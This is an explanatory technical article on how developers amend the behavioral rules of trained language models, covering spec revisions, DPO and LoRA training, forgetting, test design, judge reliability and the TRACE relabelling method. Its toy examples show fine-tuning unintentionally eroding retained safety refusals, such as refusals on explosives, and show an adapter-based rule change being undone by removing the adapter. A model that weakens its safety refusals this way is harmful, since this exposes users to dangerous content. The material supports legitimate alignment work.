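# Changing a Trained Model's Behavioral Rules: Forgetting, Ripple Effects, Residue and the Cost of Retraining

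## How a trained model holds a rule, and why one rule is hard to change alone

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. The company that trains one decides how it should behave, including which requests it should refuse, when it should add a warning, and whose instructions it should follow if a user and a business customer want different things. Each of these is a behavioral rule, a term that covers both a written statement of what the model should or should not do in some class of situations and the trained tendency to follow it. Eventually the developer has to amend a rule because a policy, a law or a collective decision has changed. The developer then has to edit the written statement and also change the tendency, which means altering a network of billions of numerical weights while keeping most of the many other rules it holds intact.

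### Where the rules come from, and why developers amend them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a written constitution. According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, the constitution first appeared in 2023, and the January 2026 revision, about 80 pages long, keeps most of the original ideas.

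Law and public opinion both influence such documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor application developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, including on behavior that could violate laws. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four candidate answers to each of a set of contested prompts, then compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the Spec as written. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political speech, sexual or graphic content and critiques of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed amendments, adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. The company concedes that 1,000 people who read English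 are a limited sample of the world's users.

More routine causes are public complaints, problems that staff find in testing, changes in higher-level policy, and new products that the old text did not cover. Together they lead to steady revision. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed in October 2026. Some added rules, such as one in October 2025 that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the model. In December 2025 OpenAI tightened the rules for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it deleted guidance written for models older than today's reasoning models.

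On 12 September 2025, OpenAI added a rule on side effects for agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. The rule says that agents should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganized the whole Spec and, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, made the rule a user-level principle. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the rule had previously been at root level, which nobody in a conversation can override. A user can now set it aside by explicit instruction. This loosens the rule on paper, though thezvi also relays an assessment by the AI model Opus that the change may make little difference, given what users could already do.

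The models themselves probably did not change on that day. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and the company is still exploring training methods for it. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", usually writes it up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior, and warns that training may lag behind. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude but admits that Claude's behavior might not always match it. An edit to the document does not itself change the model unless the developer also puts the new wording into the model's prompt.

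### How training turns a statement into a tendency

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make each token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text more probable given the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, let alone a policy.

A model's behavior comes from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can go on learning, describes the usual steps. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they give the model prompts with example answers and raise the probability of those answers. Fine-tuning in general is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. In the version that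 relies on reinforcement learning, a separate reward model, trained on the comparisons, scores the language model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model.

Suppose a rule forbids the model to state doses of prescription drugs. The model learns this rule from example answers that decline such questions and from a reward model that scores refusals higher because raters preferred them. After each batch of examples, the algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how to change every weight in the network. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, pointed out in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) that the network has billions of connections and that developers do not know which of them to adjust when a model makes a mistake. The drug rule is the joint effect of many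 small adjustments, made on top of the adjustments for every other rule, so developers cannot correct it the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of source code. Methods for targeted weight changes try to get around this, with mixed success.

A preference pair is the form of data that fits a rule most directly: one prompt with two answers, of which a rater has marked one as better. OpenAI's Spec contains examples of just this shape. For a request to help write a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant answer supplies a plan and the violating one insists on discussing the ethics first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

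$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one. The term $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the update. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. (Chen and colleagues print a shortened version that omits the reference model.)

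At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms inside the square brackets are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model comes to favor $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than the frozen copy does. If training triples the odds of the better answer against the worse one, the loss drops to 0.29 with $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.64 with $\beta = 0.1$, so a small $\beta$ leaves much more pressure to move away from the old model. To invert a rule, a developer can build pairs in which the better answer is the one that the old rule prohibited.

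A developer can leave the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, where $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$ for some small rank $r$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-8 LoRA adapter adds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This saves memory, and the developer can later remove the adapter. But the other rules may still change, because the model computes with $W + BA$ on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the amendment.

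### A toy model with two rules

Chen and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. They also compared training methods on T5-Large, an older and fairly small language model that learned language tasks one after another. A baseline called SeqLoRA, which trains an adapter task by task, ended on average 40 points below its earlier best on the old tasks. The most protective of the seven methods lost 9 points. These were general language tasks, not behavioral rules, and they caution that larger models of today's design may behave differently. Forgetting can also occur between stages of training. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, warn that a model which resumes pretraining after post-training can get worse at following instructions.

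A model with three parameters and two rules shows the mechanism. One rule is against stating drug doses and the other is against explaining how to make explosives. The model refuses a question about doses with probability $\sigma(w+a)$ and a question about explosives with probability $\sigma(w+b)$. The parameter $a$ affects only the first rule, $b$ affects only the second, and $w$, a sort of general caution, affects both. At the start, $w = 2$ and $a = b = 1$, so $w+a$ and $w+b$ both equal 3 and the model refuses 95% of each kind of question.

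The developer repeals the drug rule and fine-tunes on drug questions alone, until the drug score has fallen from 3 to −3 and the model refuses only 5% of them. Since $w$ and $a$ enter the score in the same way, each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Each ends up 3 lower, at $w = -1$ and $a = -2$, while $b$ stays at 1. The explosives score has fallen to 0, so the model now refuses only half of the questions about explosives, though no fine-tuning example mentioned them.

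Training could have avoided the harm by lowering $a$ by 6 and leaving $w$ alone. But both solutions give a drug score of −3, so drug questions alone can't be used to distinguish them. Training also has to represent the retained rules, which are the ones the amendment leaves unchanged. Methods against forgetting do this with old examples, penalties on change or separate weights. The more firmly training holds the old behavior in place, the less readily the model learns anything new. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off. Real networks are more complicated than this three-parameter example, and a developer has to measure how much two particular rules share.

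### Part of the old behavior has to go

Most research on this trade-off belongs to continual learning, the study of how models can learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Its standard goal is a low total loss over every task so far. That goal makes sense when a model learns to summarize and then to translate, because the old summaries are still correct. After a rule change, however, the old and new data can give opposite answers to the same prompt, and no setting of the weights satisfies both. Wu and colleagues noted in 2024 that keeping a model in line with changing values requires it to unlearn outdated notions and learn new ones, and that nobody had yet explored editing or unlearning in preference training.

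The forgetting rate, the usual measure, counts every drop from a model's best earlier score on an old task, even when the drop is intended. If the test for a repealed rule stays in the suite, the measure wrongly counts a fully successful repeal as severe forgetting.

Chen and colleagues call the problem continual alignment and regard it as the most under-studied part of the field. They stress that the target itself moves, because people's ideas of desirable behavior change and sometimes conflict. Their general objective, in simplified notation, is

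$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{old}}) - \gamma M_{\text{old}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current preferences, for example the DPO loss. $R$ is a retention term that grows as the model $\pi_\theta$ departs from its earlier aligned versions, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. $M_{\text{old}}$ is an optional memory of past preferences. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight retention and memory.

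When a developer repeals a rule, the retention term $R$ works against the change. It ties the new model to earlier versions that followed the repealed rule, so it preserves that rule along with the others. In the toy model, let the preference term be the squared distance of the drug score from −3, and let the retention term be the squared distance of both scores from their old value of 3. The explosives score then stays at 3, as it should, but the optimal drug score is $(3\lambda - 3)/(\lambda + 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is 0, and the model refuses half of the drug questions it should now answer. With $\lambda = 3$ it refuses 82% of them. If the developer removes the drug questions from the retention term, the optimal scores are −3 for drugs and 3 for explosives, as intended.

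Retention therefore has to be selective, but the formula has no way to distinguish behavior worth keeping from behavior that should change. Chen and colleagues describe its purpose as preserving "historically validated" behavior. This can be read to exclude a repealed rule, but then somebody must decide what to exclude before training begins. They distinguish alignment forgetting, where a model stops complying with a norm it used to follow, from alignment conflict, where two active norms are incompatible, and they judge that most current methods address only forgetting. DPO is equally indiscriminate, because it keeps the new model close to a reference model that is a copy of the one that held the old rule.

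An update can therefore fail by forgetting, as when the explosives rule decays in the toy model. Heavy protection against forgetting makes the opposite failure, residue, more likely, where the old rule persists in the model's behavior or weights. If the update is an adapter, anyone can restore the old model by removing it. An update can also be inconsistent, so that the model follows the new rule for the wordings in the training data but not for a paraphrase or a consequence. In the Stanford HAI interview, Mitchell gave an example of this inconsistency with facts instead of rules. An edited model may name the new British prime minister only in reply to one particular phrasing, or name him correctly and still get his wife wrong.

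The remaining failure is a cost out of proportion to the change. Retraining here means rerunning post-training from an earlier checkpoint with the amended rule in the data, so the developer doesn't have to overwrite a tendency that post-training has already instilled. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical to rerun the full alignment process whenever a regulation or a newly found fault calls for a targeted correction. A patch, meaning any change to a deployed model's behavior that does not rerun post-training, costs less to make, but the developer still has to find out what else it changed.

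## Defining the change and the tests it must pass

Before training, a developer needs to decide what the update should change and record how the model behaves, or it won't be able to find out what else the update changed. Most of this work is careful writing and measurement.

### The amendment as a difference between two texts

The developer starts by comparing the old wording with the new. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that does this for policy updates when checking advertisements against a platform's policy. The model has to learn the difference between the two policies, and the system challenges labels from the old policy because they may be out of date.

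Amendments come in five types. Loosening permits something the old rule prohibited, and tightening prohibits something it permitted. Inverting makes a required behavior prohibited or a prohibited one required. Adding creates a rule where there was none, and repealing removes a rule without replacing it.

A small edit can change more than its author intended. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, needed to know whether reworded safety policies still meant the same thing, so they had three annotators compare each pair of texts on six points:

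- force ("must not" or "should avoid")
- scope
- exceptions
- burden of proof
- the default decision
- how much risk counts as a violation

A developer can use the same list to find everything that an amendment changes.

Suppose the old rule is "Do not give mental-health advice; refer the user to a professional." The new one is "By default, offer supportive, non-diagnostic help with emotional difficulties. Do not diagnose a disorder or advise anyone to start, stop or change a medication." This change loosens the rule because it narrows the ban to diagnosis and medication and changes the default for other emotional difficulties from referral to help.

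The words "by default" make the new rule testable. If the rule merely allowed the model to help, a model that kept refusing everyone would not break it. Repealing the old rule has the same problem, so the developer has to state what behavior it expects instead, or name a more general rule, such as a duty to be helpful, that then applies.

### Finding the conflict cases

Training can lag behind the written rules, so the old text may not accurately describe what the model does now. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which version of the Spec OpenAI used for a given model. A model trained under the mental-health ban might already give some supportive help, or might refuse questions that the ban never covered.

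The developer therefore runs the unmodified model on a broad sample of relevant prompts that don't include the new rule, and checks whether each answer follows it. The prompts whose answers break the rule are the conflict cases.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, used a baseline of this kind with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to label 500 health claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset as REMOVE or ALLOW, without giving it a policy. They then wrote a looser and a stricter policy for each subject and scored each policy only on its conflict set, the cases where they took it to conflict with the baseline. They call this score the override success rate. The conflict set for the looser health policy contained 31.4% of the claims for Llama but 62.0% for Mistral, so a conflict set built for one model does not fit another.

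But their definition of a conflict is too broad. They put every post that the baseline allowed into the stricter policy's conflict set, even though their table of labels shows that this policy still allows harmless posts. A model that correctly keeps allowing a harmless post is then counted as resisting the change. To avoid this, a developer should first decide what the new rule requires for each prompt, and keep only the prompts on which the model's behavior differs from that.

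Prompts on which the old and new rules agree inflate the score. Let $d$ be the share of conflict cases in a test and $s$ the share of those that the updated model gets right. If the model makes no mistakes on the other prompts, its overall score is $(1-d) + ds$. With $d = 0.2$, the original model scores 80%, and an update that fixes half of the conflict cases scores 90%. On the conflict cases alone, those scores are 0% and 50%.

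Randomness in the model's answers causes a subtler error. If the old model gives acceptable help on a prompt half of the time, a single trial has an even chance of putting that prompt in the conflict set. Once there, the prompt has an even chance of passing on a rerun without any training. The developer can reduce this error by sampling several answers per prompt, and can measure what remains by rerunning the unmodified model on the finished set.

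### Five test sets

The usual measures of success come from model editing, which changes a specific output through a small, targeted change to the weights or an added memory. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define an edit as an input $x_e$ with a new target answer $y_e$. Let $f_\theta$ be the original model and $f_{\theta_e}$ the edited one, and let $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ be 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. Then

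$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,y_e)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y f_{\theta_e}(y|x_e) = y_e\}$$

$$\text{Generalization} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \in N(x_e,y_e)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y f_{\theta_e}(y|x) = y^*\}$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in O(x_e,y_e)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$$

Here $N$ contains equivalent inputs, such as rephrasings, with their target answers $y^*$, and $O$ contains unrelated inputs. Reliability is the success rate on the edited inputs, generalization is the success rate on their equivalents, and locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. Researchers still use all three, for example in *ROSE* (2026). High reliability is not enough, because an edit can also change unrelated answers. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a dataset of altered facts, it gave 99.9%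 of the new answers correctly, but only 1.0% of its unrelated answers stayed the same.

A fact has one right answer, but many different answers can comply with a rule. For rules, then, a verdict has to replace the exact match. Let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ complies with the amended rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_{\theta'}$ be the updated model. Reliability for a rule is

$$\text{Reliability}_{\text{rule}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in K}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot|x)}\,C(x,y)$$

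where $K$ is the set of conflict cases. Generalization uses the same formula on rewordings and new situations. Locality becomes the share of prompts outside the amendment on which the old and new models make the same decision, for instance to help, to help with a warning or to refuse. This measure rewards an updated model for repeating the old model's mistakes, so the developer should also check those answers for compliance.

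The mental-health illustration needs these five sets:

| Test set | Measure | Example prompt | Right behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict cases | Reliability | A user has felt low since a divorce and asks how to get through the week. | Offer supportive suggestions (the old model only refers the user elsewhere) |
| Rewordings and new situations | Generalization | The same user writes in slang; a parent asks how to support an anxious teenager. | Offer supportive suggestions |
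| Near neighbours | Locality and compliance | A user describes mood swings and asks, "Do I have bipolar disorder?" | Decline to diagnose and refer, as before |
| Retained safety rules | Locality and compliance | A user describes a plan to hurt themselves; another asks how to make explosives. | Follow the crisis rule; refuse |
| General ability | Accuracy on standard tasks | A user asks for the solution to an equation. | Answer as well as before |

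Rewordings alone are an easy test. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied the editing measures to moral judgments, using ten rewordings of the action and ten of the verb phrase for each edit. They concede that simple paraphrases miss how much moral judgments depend on context. The second set therefore also needs new situations, such as the parent's question or a request that comes up late in a conversation about work. Yao and colleagues also propose measuring an edit's consequences, which they call portability, but what follows from a changed rule is often open to dispute.

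The form of the test also affects the score. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual editing evaluation with one closer to real use. On one dataset, the reliability of the editing method ROME fell from 0.964 to 0.741 under the more realistic evaluation, and that of another method, MEND, fell from 0.967 to 0.288. A developer should therefore test complete answers, produced under the settings users will get.

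Near neighbors are the hardest prompts to choose. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that nobody can test every input outside an edit, so some researchers pick ones that closely resemble the edited input. If the prompts are too easy, the test has no value. Ripa and Davies found that their first locality measure gave every editing method the same score. They then measured changes in token probabilities, but those were close to zero throughout, and they blame the limits of their prompts and method. Better neighbors differ from a conflict case in only one respect. For example, "I feel low, what might help?" and "I feel low, is this clinical depression?" share most of their words but call for different behavior.

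*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) scores locality close to an edit separately from general abilities such as mathematical reasoning. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) adds four general-ability tasks, run before and after editing. When the edit changes a behavioral rule, testing should also include a category between these two that checks whether the model still follows the rules it was meant to keep, because a model can lose its refusals without losing its mathematical ability.

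To test the retained rules, the developer can use methods designed for a whole rulebook. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 separately testable statements and OpenAI's Spec into 197, then tests them with multi-turn adversarial conversations. In *SpecEval* (2025), one language model writes test prompts for each statement and another judges the answers. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present OpenAI's own suite as a measure of how well models follow the Spec. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* still lists evaluating adherence as an open question. The rules closest to the amended one need the most prompts, because they are likely to share the most with it in a network. In the illustration, these are the rules on drug doses and on users in crisis.

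### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the updated model passes 98% of 200 prompts for a retained rule. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test prompts as a random sample from all the prompts that the test could have contained. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error and 95% interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

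With $p = 0.98$ and $n = 200$, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points and the interval is about plus or minus 2 points. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 95.0% to 99.2% for 196 passes out of 200.

A fall from 98% to 97% would mean six failures instead of four, which is well within the noise. To detect such a loss, the developer needs a larger test. Miller's formula, with one answer per prompt, comes to

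$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the loss to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model gets its own random prompts, $V = 0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.97 \times 0.03 = 0.0487$, and a one-point loss takes about 3,800 prompts per model.

Running both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because prompts that both pass or both fail add no noise. If a share $b$ of the prompts goes from pass to fail and a share $c$ from fail to pass, then $V = b + c - (b-c)^2$. With $b = 2\%$ and $c = 1\%$, the test needs about 2,300 prompts. With $b = 1\%$ and $c = 0$, it needs about 780. A test with 200 shared prompts is unlikely to detect a one-point loss, which would turn only about two passes into failures. Even if no prompt improves,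 an exact test needs at least six such changes to reach significance at the 5% level.

These counts assume independent prompts, but 20 rewordings of each of 10 requests are not 200 independent prompts. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The required number of prompts grows with the square of the standard error, so a case like that would need nine times as many. To reduce noise, Miller recommends collecting several answers per prompt. He advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because that changes the behavior being tested.

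Testing many rules separately also produces false alarms. If a developer tests all 197 statements of OpenAI's Spec at the 5% level and the update hasn't changed the model's behavior on any of them, about five will still look significantly worse. The developer can retest those statements on new prompts to find out which losses are real.

### Who decides whether an answer complies

These calculations assume that each answer was judged correctly. Human raters who can consult the amended rule are the natural reference, but a full test can involve tens of thousands of answers, so developers often give a language model the policy text and let it judge.

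Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge and six people checked responses for violations of a rubric. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 between one person and another. *MUSE* (2026) oversampled rare kinds of answer because a random sample would have been mostly refusals. On the strictest dividing line between kinds of answer, kappa was 0.61 between judge and human and 0.56 between humans. In both papers, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

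Other results are weaker. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one human rater and the automated labels matched on only 72 of 105 responses (kappa 0.564). Three versions of the judge's prompt gave the same label on 75.1% of outputs, but this measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) comes closest to testing an amendment, because its judge applied a safety rubric with an extra clause. The judge reached kappas of 0.838 and 0.766 against human labels, but those labels came with the two datasets, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the judge applied the new clause.

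Judges also differ in how they interpret a long rulebook. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave three models the full OpenAI Spec and had them check 5,000 responses to requests that put values in conflict. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or unclear cases, and o3 flagged 35.5%. In one case the judges disagreed over whether an educational answer about loan decisions needed an explicit disclaimer. The mental-health amendment could cause the same kind of disagreement, and the developer can prevent it by stating in the new rule whether a supportive answer must recommend professional help.

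Weng and colleagues had models judge records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a policy, and tested whether rewording the policy changed the verdicts. With four small judge models, rewording that kept the meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed on an identical rerun. The largest effect came from moving an exception to the front of the policy. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. The judges therefore responded far more to a real change than to a cosmetic one, although Weng and colleagues call the two reactions comparable in strength. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips from rewording. Weng and colleagues still rate it fragile because 31% of its flips fell on clear cases, but these may be ordinary rerun noise.

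The developer should judge the old and new models' answers with the same judge and the same policy wording, then repeat the comparison with an equivalent wording to see whether the result holds. The judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Mental-health advice is probably closer to finance, since a sympathetic answer can contain a diagnosis that is easy to miss.

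Judge errors also increase the number of prompts needed. If a judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, a true fall from 98% to 97% appears as a fall from 93.2% to 92.3%. Because the measured fall is smaller and the noise is greater, the test with separate prompts needs about 13,000 prompts per model instead of 3,800. It is often cheaper to have people reread every answer on which the verdict changed between the old model and the new one, along with a sample of the rest.

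### Thresholds fixed in advance

With five test sets and perhaps 200 retained rules, a developer who looks at the results before choosing a standard can nearly always find one that the update meets. Weng and colleagues guarded against this by registering beforehand that only an excess flip rate above 5% would count as practically significant.

For the mental-health amendment, a developer might require at least 95% compliance on conflict cases and 90% on rewordings and new situations. It might allow a drop of at most 2 points on near neighbours and on general ability, and 1 point on each retained safety rule. These figures are illustrative. A stricter limit for the safety rules makes sense if breaking one does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

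The developer should require the whole 95% interval for the loss to lie below the limit. "No statistically significant loss" is a bad criterion because smaller tests are easier to pass. Suppose the update has no real effect on a retained rule and 1% of prompts flip in each direction by chance. The test then needs about 1,600 shared prompts to give the update an 80% chance of passing a one-point limit. For rules where a single failure would be serious, even a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. Zero failures in 200 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%, and it takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure to lower that bound to 0.1%.

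The developer should also decide beforehand which failures block release and which only call for more training. If the model fails a test, the developer will probably study the failures and write new training examples to fix them, after which those test prompts can no longer give an unbiased result. The developer should therefore base the final decision on prompts that nobody has used for training or diagnosis.

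## Turning an amended rule into training data

Once the tests exist, the developer needs separate data to train on. People can compare answers under the amended rule, the developer can relabel preference pairs it already has, or a language model can generate documents and reasoning from the rule's new text.

Fresh human labels are the most direct source of training data. For the mental-health amendment, raters would read the new wording and choose between the current model's answers to prompts like the conflict cases. Such labels can cover situations that no older dataset contains. But in *The Realignment Problem*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) reject a full new round of labelling as untenable, comparing it to rebuilding a skyscraper whenever the zoning code changes. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version adds that guidelines can be ambiguous, annotators' interpretations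 drift, and consistency falls as the work grows. The human raters in *EUDAIMONIA* and *MUSE* sometimes disagreed even with a fixed rubric.

### Relabelling old preference pairs

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose reusing the old pairs. They published their method, TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), as a preprint in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Each old pair has a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that won under the old rule and an answer $y_l$ that lost. A judge model reads the new policy and decides, for each answer separately, whether it complies. The two verdicts determine what training does with the pair, as in these invented examples for the mental-health amendment:

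| Prompt | Old winner | Old loser | Verdict under the new rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've felt low since my divorce. How do I get through the week?" | Only refers the user to a professional | Suggests daily walks and calling a friend | Only the loser complies | Invert |
| "I've felt low for months. What should I do?" | Only refers the user to a professional | Diagnoses depression and recommends an antidepressant | Neither complies | Suppress both |
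| "Do I have bipolar disorder?" | Declines to diagnose and refers | Diagnoses bipolar disorder | The winner complies | Retain |

The antidepressant pair shows why the judge has to check both answers. A simpler method would check only the winner and swap the labels whenever it breaks the new rule. Here that would train the model to diagnose and recommend medication, which both the old and new rules prohibit. Sen Sharma and colleagues use the term "false dichotomy" for the mistake of assuming that the old loser must be right because the old winner is now wrong.

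If both answers comply with the new rule, TRACE retains the pair because, as Sen Sharma and colleagues explain in their conference slides, it contains no new preference signal. This can stop a loosened rule from changing the model's behavior. If the new rule merely allowed supportive help, a bare referral would still comply, so TRACE would retain the divorce pair and training would hold the model to its old refusal. The actual amendment includes the words "by default", which make the referral a violation, so TRACE inverts the pair.

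How useful the old data is also depends on the type of amendment. After a rule is loosened, many rejected answers that broke the old ban now comply, so the dataset already contains examples of the desired behavior. Tightening a rule is harder because a preferred answer that breaks the stricter rule is often paired with a rejected answer that broke even the lenient one, which leaves no correct example. Such a pair is still useful if the rejected answer was a refusal that was unnecessary under the old rule but is required under the new one. A newly added rule may require something, such as a disclosure, that none of the old answers contains.

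### The three losses

For an inverted pair, TRACE uses the DPO loss with the answers swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{invert}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}$$

For the divorce pair with $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta$ starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693. Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, and training makes each token of the supportive answer about 5% more probable and each token of the referral about 5% less probable. The two log-ratios are then about 5 and −5, so $\Delta = 10$ and the loss is 0.313. The odds of the supportive answer against the referral have grown by a factor of about 22,000, but the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is still about half its initial size. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value in the example command that the researchers published, the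 same $\Delta$ would give a loss of 0.049 and a gradient about a tenth of its initial size.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so $\Delta$ also reaches 10 if the supportive answer's log-ratio falls to −5 and the referral's falls to −15. The model is then less likely to give either answer, and the loss doesn't specify what it will say instead.

For a pair in which neither answer complies, the loss has one term for each:

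$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = -\sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} \log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

This loss comes from negative preference optimization, a method for unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing particular outputs. The loss falls as both answers become less probable, but it doesn't train the model toward a replacement. TRACE therefore has an optional step in which a language model writes a compliant answer $y_c$ and the model being trained learns to prefer it to $y_w$. The preprint's evaluation used these corrections without a human check, so TRACE may still need new answers even though it avoids new human labels.

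For retained pairs, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the reference model and the model in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\right)$$

This term is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. It excludes conflicting pairs, which makes retention selective in the way the toy model with two rules showed to be necessary.

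The ICML version combines the three as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACE}} = \sum_{i \in \text{conflicts}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i + \alpha \sum_{j \in \text{retained}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain},j}$$

where the conflicts are the inverted and suppressed pairs, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for that kind of pair, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of retention.

### Weighting the conflicts

The weight $w_i$ measures whether training on one conflict would move the model in the same direction as the whole amendment. Before training, the algorithm assembles a small batch of pairs, ordered as the new policy requires. It computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on that batch and the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each conflict. The weight is their dot product, $w_i = g \cdot g_i$.

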